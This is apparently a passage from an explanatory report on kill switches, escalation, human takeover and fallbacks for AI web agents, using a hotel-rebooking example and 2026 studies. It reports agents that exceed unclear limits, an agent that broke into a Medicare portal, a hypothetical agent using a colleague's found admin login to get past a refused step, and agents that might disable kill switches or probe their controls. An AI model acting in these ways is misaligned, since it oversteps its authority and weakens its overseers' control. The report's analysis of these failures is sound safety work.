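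Most of these methods are forms of revocation, though they go by other names, and they have the same limits. A gateway can cut off only the traffic that passes through it. A cloud platform can withdraw the permissions it granted, but not the cookie that a travel site gave the agent's browser.

Some critics doubt that a general kill switch is possible. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security calls it "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet globally. He recommends instead that each firm control its own agents and defend itself against everyone else's. His company sells tools for keeping track of agents, so he has an interest in that approach. His comparison is fair for a single switch that would stop every agent everywhere, but it applies less to a switch for one company's agents, provided that the company knows which agents it has.

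IT Brew also suggests that an agent able to escape its limits might disable the switch. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that organisations forbid agents to change their own privileges. Revocation needs at least this restriction to work. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them. Organisations therefore have reason to keep more than one way of cutting off access, with at least one on a system the agent can't reach.

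The most practical objection is that a company has to know about an agent before it can switch it off. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* takes its title from an NCSC briefing on unapproved AI use. The article also cites Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Microsoft sells approved alternatives, and the figure covers chatbots as well as agents, so the share who have let an unapproved agent into a company account is probably much lower, but even a small share would mean that a kill switch misses some agents.

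Suppose the manager pays for the hotel agent herself and runs it in a browser at home. It isn't in her employer's registry, its traffic doesn't pass through the company gateway, and no administrator can shut it off directly. But the travel account belongs to the employer. If someone there notices the cancellations, the company can change the password and sign the account out on every device. This would lock out both the agent and the manager, and nobody would have to identify the agent first.

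## What an agent does when it gets stuck

In escalation, the agent or its harness detects a problem first and passes it to a person, whereas the interventions described so far begin when a person notices that something is wrong.

An agent is stuck when it has no next action that would advance the task and stay within what the user wants and allows. A stuck agent may still look busy, for example by clicking the same unresponsive button forty times. An agent is also stuck if it could finish the hotel task in three clicks, but only by guessing which guest the office manager meant when two are named Martin.

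### Four ways of getting stuck

| Kind | Example in the hotel task | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | The travel site shows a login page or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors), or the bank wants to verify the payment | A person signs in, solves the puzzle or confirms the payment |
| Looping | The agent keeps entering a date that the site's calendar keeps resetting | Another approach, or a person who does the step by hand |
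| Uncertain | The instruction says "the week after", and two different weeks fit | An answer from the manager |
| Lacking authority | The only free room costs more than the manager may spend | Permission from her employer |

Each kind of problem may need a different person to solve it. The manager knows which week the guest meant, but she can't raise her own spending limit. A technician who can get the agent past a broken calendar doesn't know the guest's plans.

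*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that users stepped in when an agent repeated invalid or redundant actions, and when it overlooked a requirement such as a price limit. Participants also said they often didn't mention a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw what the agent was doing. An agent therefore can't clear up some uncertainty in advance, because the user hasn't thought of the question yet.

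### How a harness detects it

The simplest way to stop a stuck agent is to limit its steps or time. Suppose rebooking a room usually takes 40 actions and the harness allows 80. If the agent starts looping at action 10, the limit stops it 70 actions later. A limit doesn't catch wrong guesses, because an agent that guesses finishes early. Like an expiring credential, a limit can also stop the agent after it has cancelled the old booking but before it has made the new one.

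The harness can catch a loop sooner by comparing page states. If the agent requests the same action on the same page three times and nothing changes, the harness can pause the run after 3 actions instead of 70. But a rotating advert can make otherwise identical pages look different, and an agent that reloads a page while waiting for a confirmation looks like it is looping.

Login forms and CAPTCHAs are usually easy to recognise. OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, and to hand back control when it got stuck.

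A harness can't detect a model's uncertainty directly, so it depends on the model to report it. It also depends on the model to report when it lacks the authority to act, unless a developer has written the limit into the harness, for example by holding any payment above 350 dollars. The harness can still check the model's reports against a record of the conversation. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose harness counts clarifying questions and requests for a human. The model can propose a handover, but a fixed rule based on these counts determines whether it happens.

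### The escalation path

Suppose the old booking has free cancellation until 6 pm, and at 4 pm the agent finds that the only room for the new dates costs 380 dollars, 30 more than the manager may spend. An escalation path settles five things:

1. **Who gets the question.** The manager can't approve the extra 30 dollars, so the question should go to whoever can, with a copy to her.
2. **What the message contains.** "One room is free for 14 to 16 May at 380 dollars, 30 over the limit. I have not cancelled the old booking, and free cancellation ends at 6 pm. Shall I book?" The reader can answer this without opening the agent's log.
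3. **What the agent may do meanwhile.** It can draft the email to the guest and look for other hotels, but it may not cancel, book or send anything.
4. **What happens if nobody answers.** Silence is not approval. At 5 pm the harness passes the question on.
5. **Who is next.** A colleague with the same authority gets the question, and after that perhaps a duty desk. If nobody replies by 6 pm, the agent leaves the old booking alone and reports that it did.

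The last default costs the employer 300 dollars if the guest doesn't come and the booking is no longer refundable. Cancelling would leave the guest without a room if the new dates fall through. The harness has no basis for choosing between the two, so the manager should set the default when she gives the instruction.

*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) includes one set of instructions for web agents that is a reasonable model for wording the question. Under these instructions, the agent explores the page first, asks only if it can't proceed, and asks a specific question that mentions what it has already tried.

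It is harder to decide how long an agent should search before asking a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) treats this as a mathematical problem in which searching, interrupting a person and waiting each carry a penalty. In one example, there is a 60% chance that the missing answer is in the records, and if it is, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there, and after five failures the next search has about a 2% chance of success.

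If interrupting the person does little harm, the best plan in this example is for the agent to ask at once, keep searching while it waits for a reply, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. If an interruption is eight times as bad as one period of delay, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

An agent with other useful work to do may also do better to ask earlier, because it can keep working while the person answers. With one set of parameters in the model, adding a single unit of such work raised the chance that the person had to answer under the best plan from 50% to 75%. A developer who prefers agents that seldom ask may therefore choose the worse design. However, the model assumes that people always answer correctly and that the agent has good estimates of all these probabilities, and both assumptions are doubtful.

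### One user or a support team

When a consumer agent gets stuck, the user is normally the only person it can ask. She knows what she wants and can approve nearly anything, but she may be asleep. An organisation can have someone on duty at all hours, but that person has to work out what the agent was doing and may not have the authority to decide.

A person who answers questions from several agents shouldn't always take the most urgent one first. In an example from Wang, Liu and Wang, one agent has an urgent question whose answer is probably in the records, and a second agent has a less urgent question. If only these two are waiting, the person should take the urgent one. If a third question arrives that only a person can answer, she should start with the second and let the first agent search the records, because that search will probably succeed and leave her free for the third.

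A field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, gives the best evidence on how handovers to a support team turn out. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer-service workers in August 2024. Alibaba randomly chose some of them to supervise an AI agent that handled routine chats, while the others handled every chat themselves. Monitoring software passed a chat to the supervisor when the agent couldn't handle the customer's problem or the customer became frustrated. Supervisors could also choose to take over earlier.

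The table compares 11,069 chats that the agent started with similar chats that people handled throughout.

| Why a person took over | Share of chats | Length of chat | Customer rating (out of 5) | Customers who came back within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem beyond the agent | 44.1% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Frustrated customer | 8.6% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points more |
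| Supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower | No clear change |

Handovers prompted by frustration tended to come late in the chat. Supervisors then replied more slowly, wrote less and did less to find a solution than after other handovers. The researchers suspect the supervisors saw little chance of rescuing the conversation. Pay may have played a part, since Alibaba apparently paid supervisors by the number of chats they took over, without the quality bonus it gave for other chats, but it paid this way for all handovers.

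The experiment assigned workers at random, but not the reasons for a handover. Customers who became frustrated with the agent may have had harder problems than the matched customers, which would make late handovers look worse than they are. Even so, the results favour escalating early. In the hotel task, that means asking a person before the cancellation, while they can still choose between two bookings.

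### When asking is worth it

An agent should ask when the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause exceeds the cost of asking:

chance of error × loss > cost of asking

Suppose there is a 4% chance that the agent has the wrong dates for a non-refundable $300 booking. The expected loss is 0.04 × $300 = $12. Answering a question from the agent would take the manager two minutes, which cost about $1 at $30 an hour, so the agent should ask. If she could change the dates for a $10 fee, the expected loss would be only $0.40 and the agent should proceed.

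*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) expresses the same rule as a confidence threshold. The agent should ask if its probability of being right is below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ loss). The threshold is 99.7% for the non-refundable booking and 90% for the one with the change fee, so an agent that is 96% sure should ask before making the first but can make the second without asking.

Delay adds to the cost of asking. If there is a 5% chance that the room sells out before the manager replies, and a comparable room costs 150 dollars more, waiting costs another 7.50 dollars on average. Asking is still worthwhile for the non-refundable booking, but the expected saving is much smaller.

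The answer also has to be able to change what the agent does. If only one room is left, an agent that doesn't know whether the guest prefers a high floor gains nothing by asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have the agent estimate how much each possible answer would improve its choice, and ask only if the average improvement exceeds a set penalty for asking. They tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and vague shopping requests. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. Most of the alternatives had to be tuned separately for each task, for example by setting a confidence level below which the agent asks. However, the researchers chose the penalty themselves, and a model estimated the probabilities.

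An agent can misjudge how likely it is to be right. If it is right 96% of the time but estimates 99.8%, it calculates an expected loss of 60 cents and books without asking, although the true expected loss is 12 dollars. Underestimating is cheaper. With the change fee, an agent that wrongly estimates 80% spends 1 dollar of the manager's time to avoid an expected loss of 40 cents.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, including whether hotel guests would keep or cancel their bookings. They first told each model how accurate a prediction was likely to be and noted when it escalated. GPT-5-mini tended to escalate only below about 53% accuracy, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so below about 91%. Without that information, in 201 of 304 cases (66%) the models behaved as if they were more accurate than they were. The researchers inferred this from how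 often the models escalated, so the result may partly reflect a general tendency not to escalate rather than overconfidence.

Telling a model how much worse an error was than an escalation helped if the model could also reason more. When an error counted as four times as bad as an escalation, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time without being told this, and 87% of the time when it was told and reasoned more. Extra training on worked examples brought another model close to 100%, but that fell to about 84% when the researchers withheld the figure for the model's accuracy and it made one up. The model had learned to apply the rule but still couldn't reliably estimate its own accuracy.

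For the non-refundable booking, a reliable estimate is very hard to get. To show with 95% confidence that an agent errs less than once in 300 bookings, a developer would need about 900 consecutive bookings without an error. It is simpler to have the harness require approval before every non-refundable payment, whatever the model estimates.

Suppose the manager is as inattentive as Anthropic's paid testers were after 50 or more prompts, and catches only 5% of errors. Asking her would then reduce the expected loss from $12 to $11.40. If she spent only ten seconds on the question, her time would cost 8 cents, so asking would still be worthwhile, but nobody should count the booking as checked. Each unnecessary question also adds to approval fatigue, which the two minutes don't account for.

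### Whether agents ask at the right moment

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and made three to five essential facts in each missing, ambiguous or contradictory. The agent could put questions to a simulated person, who answered only those that were aimed at one of these gaps. These are the results for the database tasks, where a task counts as solved if the agent managed it in at least one of three attempts:

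| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

The models solved 67% to 85% of the programming tasks when they were given all the facts, and at most 9% when they had to ask for missing ones. The scoring is harsh, because an agent that asks about three of four missing facts fails just like one that asks about none. But the models also overlooked many of the missing facts, and the two GPT models overlooked most of them.

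Having the agent ask all its questions at the start wouldn't solve this. When Claude had only the description of a database task, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could also explore the database. An agent on the travel site likewise learns the refund terms only when it reaches the page that shows them.

The test closest to the hotel task is *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), which uses simulated versions of everyday apps for shopping, email and payments. Each of its 516 tasks contains an ambiguous request, an impossible one, a step that needs the user's approval, or a combination of these. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward an email to an address that doesn't exist. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 49% of all tasks and 36% of those that combined several of these.

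GPT-5.5 succeeded 42% of the time. When the researchers included the user's answers in the instructions from the start, it succeeded 78% of the time, so the need to ask accounts for much of the difficulty. Some agents didn't notice that information was missing. Others noticed but invented an answer, asked too vaguely to get a useful one, or forgot part of the original request after the user replied. Asking more questions didn't reliably help, since some agents that asked more scored lower.

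Agents can do better in a narrow field. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that sorts customer-service cases in a regulated industry. In its developers' tests, over 90% of the agent's handovers to staff were correct, and it made over 90% of the handovers it should have made.

Figures from real use show how often an agent asks, but not whether it asks at the right time. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reasons for stopping were:

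| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and it takes the fact that Claude asks more often on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that features such as planning mode may affect the numbers. Claude itself classified its reasons for asking.

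### Working around a block

Suppose the travel site only lets customers cancel the booking by phone. The agent can read the manager's mailbox, which contains an old message with a colleague's administrator login for the same travel account. The agent could use that login to finish the task.

A good agent looks for another way around a broken button, but a refused login, a CAPTCHA or a spending limit is usually there because somebody decided it should be. Both kinds of problem are returned to the model as failed actions, and a model that has learned to finish tasks may try to get around either one. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal had first failed to get non-public data from another government body.

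*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents behave when the limits on their actions are unclear. It covered 20,160 runs of five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks. Some of the available tools gave access to protected information or performed actions outside the limits of the task.

| How the instructions treated the limits | Finished the task | Stayed within the limits |
|---|---|---|
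| Stated them clearly | 77% | 99% |
| Left them ambiguous | 72% | 47% |
| Left them out | 78% | 5% |

The last row doesn't show that agents defy limits, because nobody had told them about the limits. The middle row is more worrying, since the agents had reason to ask and usually went ahead without asking. An agent tends to stop when it lacks a goal, but it can keep working without knowing its limits. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised success by only about 3 percentage points when the limits were unclear, compared with 24 points when the goal was missing.

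How often agents asked also depended on the harness. Across all the incomplete instructions, agents asked in 27% of runs in one harness and in 9% to 11% in the other three. The average rates varied less between models than between harnesses, so a developer may be able to get an agent to ask more often without changing the model.

The ask-or-proceed rule gives the wrong answer in the case of the colleague's login. The agent could be 99% sure, and correctly so, that the manager wants the room cancelled, but it doesn't have permission to use that login. The calculation also leaves out losses that may fall on the colleague or the travel site. A fixed rule is safer. After a refusal, the agent may try again or use another route that the site offers to the same account. If the only way forward needs someone else's login or gets past a security check, the harness should escalate. This will produce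 some unnecessary questions, because some refusals are just faults.

Claude Code's auto mode has a weaker version of this rule. It prompts a blocked agent to try workarounds before handing control to the user, so its safety depends on the classifier that checks each new attempt.

Training can make this problem worse or better. Trinh and colleagues point out that common tests give a lucky guess the same score as a question that led to the right answer. When they rewarded a mid-sized model for well-aimed questions, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. A developer who wants this behaviour on the travel site would have to score an agent higher for leaving the task unfinished and reporting that the hotel booking needs a phone call than for cancelling with the colleague's login.

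## Taking over the session and reaching the service without the agent

When the travel site accepts cancellations only by phone, or the agent can't operate the site's calendar, a person has to finish the job. In a takeover, the office manager works in the agent's browser session, with its login, half-filled form and current page. She can instead use a fallback, which is any route outside that session, such as her own browser, a phone call or the hotel's front desk.

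A takeover is usually quicker because she starts where the agent stopped, but it depends on everything the agent depended on. If the travel site has locked the account, or the company that runs the remote browser has an outage, she can't take over the session and needs a fallback.

### How a takeover works

The agent has to be fully paused before the manager uses the page. If the harness is still carrying out a batch of clicks, her clicks and the agent's may both change the same form.

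*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chrome extension that highlights each action the agent proposes and carries it out after five seconds unless the user objects. Five seconds is too short for the manager in the earlier example, who needed ten to react. According to the AI Agent Index, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, since retired, could also go ahead in some cases when the user gave no feedback. For a cancellation, the harness should wait for the user to answer.

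When a user takes over a session, she controls the mouse and keyboard. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), an experimental system from Microsoft, this happens as soon as she acts in the agent's browser window. Approval gates no longer protect her, because they hold only the agent's clicks for approval.

What the agent records while the user has control depends on the product. OpenAI said that ChatGPT agent took no screenshots during a takeover, which kept passwords and card numbers out of the model's view. OpenAI doesn't repeat that promise in its instructions for the current cloud browser. Passwords go through a separate secure form there, but anything else the user types during a takeover may not be private. CowPilot logs the user's clicks and typing. A language model then converts the log into a list of actions in the same format as the agent's own, and the agent reads the list when it resumes.

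An agent that protects privacy by not recording a takeover may therefore not know what the user did during it. Suppose the manager books the room for 14 May, goes back to the site's home page and returns control. The agent sees the home page and remembers an unfinished form, so it may book a second room. She can prevent this with a message such as "I have booked 14 to 16 May. Do not book anything. Just email the guest." ChatGPT agent tried to continue from where it had stopped, but it sometimes had to set up the run again or repeat its request for a takeover.

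The harness can also check the page itself. TaskVM, the prototype in *Task-State Governance*, displays the values the user wants, the facts that must not change and what the application currently shows. A separate model checks fresh screenshots against those values and facts, and if someone else has changed a record, the system flags the conflict instead of overwriting the record. In a study with 37 participants, people felt more in control of recovery with TaskVM than with a chat interface, and trusted it more. Both conditions replayed the same executions, so the study measured how people felt, not whether they recovered better.

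A takeover can also leave the agent with more access than before. If the manager signs in to the travel site while she has control, the session is still open when she hands the browser back.

### Cloud browsers and the user's own browser

| | ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Gemini's auto browse in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Where the browser runs | A remote computer | The user's computer |
| How to take over | Ask ChatGPT, which supplies a link | Click "Take over task" on the task's tab |
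| How to hand back | Not explained in OpenAI's instructions | Click "Resume" or "Give back task" |
| Logins | Separate from those on the user's device | Those in the user's own Chrome |
| If the site blocks the agent | Open the page in another browser and sign in again | Carry on in the same browser |

OpenAI has ChatGPT prompt the user to take over when the agent gets stuck. A user who wants control sooner has to ask for it in the chat. This is probably less dependable than a button, because the request may have to wait until the model processes it.

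In Chrome, taking over from the agent is almost the same as using the service without it. If Google's model stops responding, the manager still has the tab, the login and the half-filled form on her own machine. An outage at OpenAI may cut her off from both the agent and its browser.

Google also builds takeovers into ordinary tasks. It says Gemini may hand over to the user to accept terms of service, create an account or complete a payment. At the launch in January 2026, 9to5Google reported that the user had to press the final button to buy something or post on social media. A rebooking would therefore normally include a takeover at the payment page. Google warns that Gemini may also ask the user to take over steps it could do itself.

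Taking over the agent's browser doesn't always get a person past a block. Two of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI met CAPTCHAs they couldn't pass even when they controlled the browser themselves. The sites may have been blocking the browser regardless of who was using it, in which case only a different browser would help.

### Experiments with shared control

Huq and colleagues tested CowPilot on 27 tasks from WebArena, a set of test websites, with two models from 2024.

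| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task | Person's share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 | 47% |
| A person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 | 100% |

With GPT-4o, roughly one human step per task nearly doubled the success rate. People typically stepped in when the agent was looping or had clicked something obviously wrong, such as "Customers" when it was looking for an order. The comparison with people working alone is much weaker, because a difference of 6 percentage points is fewer than two of the 27 tasks, and the people were three of the paper's authors, who knew the system well. The step count also leaves out the effort of watching the agent, which people had to do in order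 to step in.

For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, the same research group then had 20 participants each do 20 tasks on live websites with CowPilot. People's share of the steps is uncertain, because the paper's totals give about 35% while its averages per task imply about 16%.

The participants fell into four groups. One group rarely intervened. Another intervened often, alternating with the agent. A third made brief corrections early on and consistently gave control back. The fourth intervened rarely and late, and then usually finished the task themselves. A product that assumes users will soon hand control back after every takeover will suit this last group badly.

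The researchers also trained models to predict when a user would want to step in. Users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful than those without it, but the ratings don't measure whether the agents completed more tasks.

The main experiment in *Magentic-UI* tested users helping the agent, not taking over from it. A language model played the user while the agent, running on GPT-4o, worked through 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants. The agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% when the simulated user had notes on how to solve each question. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. The simulated user had no tools, so it could never operate the browser. In 18% of tasks, it supplied the final answer because the agent had none. When a stronger model without notes played the user, the score was 42.6%.

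The 12 real users ran three tasks at once, including a pizza order. Several had no difficulty returning to a task, because the system summarised what it had done. Two found it hard, and one of them said that it was difficult to work out what had happened after missing the moment. Two participants suggested adding a summary of every task's current state. The manager would need such a summary most in a takeover, when she has to act on a page she didn't open.

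People can also work beside an agent without pausing it. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) studied 255 turns in a shared design workspace. In 29.8% of them, users left the agent to work alone, and in 14.1% they only watched. In others, a user did one of the agent's pending subtasks while the agent did another. Two people can safely draw on different parts of a canvas, but a manager who books the room on the travel site while the agent is still running may end up with two bookings.

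*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points to older research on transferring control, which weighs the quality of the decision against delay and the effort of coordination. Suppose rebooking by hand takes six minutes. Each takeover takes the manager one minute to understand the page, half a minute to fix the problem and half a minute to tell the agent what she changed. If she takes over once, using the agent still saves her four minutes, but three takeovers use up all six. If the agent gets stuck a second time, she should probably finish the task herself.

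### The guest at the hotel desk

Suppose the guest has his own agent and tells it to move his booking while he is on the train. The travel site wrongly flags the agent's rapid clicks as an attack and locks his account. He stops the agent, but taking over its session doesn't help because that is locked too. He arrives at the hotel at 11 pm without knowing whether he has a room.

**He needs his own way to prove who he is.** To unlock the account, he needs the password and a working recovery method. If he has just changed his mailbox password to shut out the agent, and recovery codes go to that mailbox, he needs to have the new password with him. At the desk, a passport and the card he paid with may be enough.

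**A record of what the agent did.** He has to find out whether the agent cancelled the old booking and whether it made a new one. Chrome marks the pages Gemini visited in the browser history, but a visit to the payment page doesn't prove that the payment went through. In the business versions of ChatGPT agent, the compliance log included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions. The travel site's confirmation email is better evidence, especially if he has a copy that the agent can't delete.

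**A route that a person can use.** The receptionist can search the hotel's own system for his name, but he needs someone at the travel site to unlock an account there or refund money the site has taken. A help page that requires him to sign in first is useless to him. Routes for people could also get worse as services build more for agents. Google's *The new era of browsing* announces support for a commerce standard, developed with Shopify, Etsy and others, that lets agents act on a user's behalf. A shop whose customers mostly send agents has less reason to maintain its ordinary pages, though the standard doesn't require it to neglect them.

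**Someone has to know the task.** The receptionist has to know how to find a booking without its reference number, and what she may do if the travel site's records differ from the hotel's. The guest has to know not to pay for a second room before she has looked for his booking.

If the hotel has his reservation, he can have a key within minutes and deal with the account in the morning. If the agent cancelled it and the hotel is full, all four together won't get him a room. It is still worth a few minutes before the trip to save the confirmation number, the hotel's phone number and his recovery codes somewhere the agent can't access.

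### Slow takeovers and lost skills

Research on other kinds of automation suggests that a person may take over badly because she does not yet understand the situation or has forgotten how to do the task.

Driving is the usual example of the first. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) studies the first seconds after an automated car returns control, when the driver's mental state changes rapidly and the risk is higher. The researchers recorded the steering, braking and throttle of 41 people in a simulator during those seconds.

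A manager who takes over from a web agent also needs to catch up, but usually less urgently than a driver in a moving car, because the browser can stay paused while she reads the page. She has to hurry only if there is a deadline, such as a login about to expire, a room the site is holding for ten minutes or free cancellation that ends at 6 pm. A good handover message therefore starts with any deadline.

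Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic statement of the second problem. Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the routine work that keeps people in practice and leaves them the rare cases that need the most skill. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still flew quite well by hand, even if they seldom practised, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or deciding which navigation step came next.

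Office work plausibly follows the same pattern, though this is an inference. After a year of leaving bookings to an agent, the manager will still know how to click "Confirm", but she may no longer remember which rates are refundable, whom to call at the hotel, or why she should book the new room before cancelling the old one. A website also adds a problem that a cockpit doesn't, because its layout may have changed each time she returns.

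Practice takes little time. If the office changes 50 bookings a year and she does every tenth one herself, at six minutes each, she spends half an hour a year on it. Organisations can lose the skill too. Perez (2026, *The Law of Stop*) observes that airlines don't build their aircraft but have kept their own engineers, while companies that deploy AI depend far more on the provider.

### Fallbacks that do not depend on AI

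Perez, a law professor, argues that the law should plan for stops that fail. In his study of 1,213 recorded AI harms, nothing stopped the system in about 80% of cases. Language models classified the incidents, and few incidents involved agents, so the figure doesn't show how often stops fail on web agents. His argument depends only on some stops failing.

Perez proposes that equipment controlled by an agent should have a manual stop that anyone present can use. He also proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a duty to maintain a minimum service, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments, during an AI-related interruption. Existing American continuity rules for health data, the power grid and banks require emergency and recovery planning, but he finds that none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI.

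Perez would also delay when certain actions become final, and store essential records where the agent can't reach them. The delay would have helped the guest most. If the travel site had to hold a cancelled room for an hour, the guest could have recovered it, but the hotel couldn't have sold the room to anyone else in that hour. Perez accepts this kind of drawback only where the possible harm justifies it, and losing a hotel room may not be harmful enough.

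The idea of a human alternative is older than web agents. The White House's nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, included human alternatives and fallback among its five principles for automated systems. Under this principle, people should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a person who can fix a problem.

Binding rules cover parts of this. Perez describes a Colorado right, starting in January 2027, to request human review of adverse decisions in fields such as lending, employment and medicine. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, and EU data protection law gives them a right to human intervention in fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A locked travel account would probably fall outside all three. The EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant to the guest's problem.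 It requires online intermediaries, which would normally include a travel site that lists other companies' rooms, to offer users a means of contact that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. But it sets no deadline for replies, so it may not help him at 11 pm.

The main objection is cost. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 8,760 hours a year, or about $263,000 at $30 an hour. That is about 26 cents per booking for a site with a million bookings a year, but about $13 for a site with 20,000, which could exceed its profit on a room. Colorado's right applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which allows for this objection.

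The objection is strong against requiring every small service to staff a phone line day and night, but weaker against a minimum requirement that uses people already at work. For example, the travel site could give the hotel's receptionist a way to confirm a booking when the customer's account is locked.

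## Who may order a stop, and what the law requires

Suppose the office manager is at lunch, and a colleague passing her desk sees the agent about to cancel the wrong room booking. The colleague is able to stop it by clicking Stop. The employer's rules determine whether she has the authority to do so, but they probably don't mention this situation. She almost certainly has no duty to stop it.

A regulator may have the authority to order a stop but no way to carry it out. The travel site can lock the account within seconds, but it normally has no duty to question a cancellation from a logged-in customer.

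People can fail to stop a machine even when they are able and allowed to. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, which anyone may use in an emergency. He died ten days later. Requiring people to stop doesn't guarantee that they will, either. Airline rules require pilots to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but pilots do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

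### Four questions about any stop

Perez objects to the term "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like a purely technical problem. In the October 2026 version of *The Law of Stop*, he divides the problem into four dimensions. For the hotel task, the answers might look like this:

| Dimension | Question | Hotel task |
|---|---|---|
| Technical affordances | What can people interrupt, how fast, and with what side effects? | The run, the login and the model's replies, but not an email already sent |
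| Interruption authority | Who may stop it, and who may object? | The manager for her own run, her employer for any run on its account, the travel site within its terms |
| Epistemic triggers | What evidence is enough? | For the manager, a doubt about the dates; for the travel site, perhaps signs of fraud |
| Epistemic standing | Whose knowledge counts? | The manager knows the guest's plans, the travel site knows the state of the booking, and the model provider knows the model's faults |

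The evidence required should depend on how many people the stop affects. The manager can stop her own run on a hunch, because she loses only about a minute if she is wrong. If a model provider cuts off 100,000 runs and each interruption costs someone a dollar, a mistake costs $100,000, so the provider needs much stronger evidence.

The person who notices a problem often isn't entitled to act on it. California addressed this in its oil refinery rules after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant. Under those rules, any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. An employer could adapt this for agents by letting any colleague pause a run but only the manager or an administrator end it or revoke the agent's login. The colleague at the manager's empty desk would then know what she may do, and the browser would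 stay on the booking page until the manager returned.

Perez also compares agents with older machines. Stopping an escalator is generally safe, so anyone may do it. A chemical plant needs a planned sequence, because an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or leak it was meant to prevent. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others, so drivers and controllers have to coordinate. The hotel task shares the last two difficulties. A halt at the wrong moment leaves the guest without a room, and the travel site and the mail service don't coordinate. Unlike these machines, an agent may also find a way around the stop.

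### What stopped harmful AI systems in practice

Perez's estimate that nothing stops a harmful AI system about 80% of the time comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents under rules he had fixed beforehand. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213.

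The study counted an intervention as a stop only if it came before the harm was complete. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the study did not count this as a stop because the harm was already complete. If the manager halted the agent after it had cancelled the wrong room, that would not count as a stop either.

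Institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting off access | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff in the system itself | 32 |

For each incident without a stop, the study also asked what could have stopped the system. Sometimes a stop was available and nobody used it. In other cases the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it or require its use, or the technology itself was missing. The results depend heavily on how autonomous the system was. (The first two columns of results follow from Perez's totals and percentages.)

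| Type of system | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
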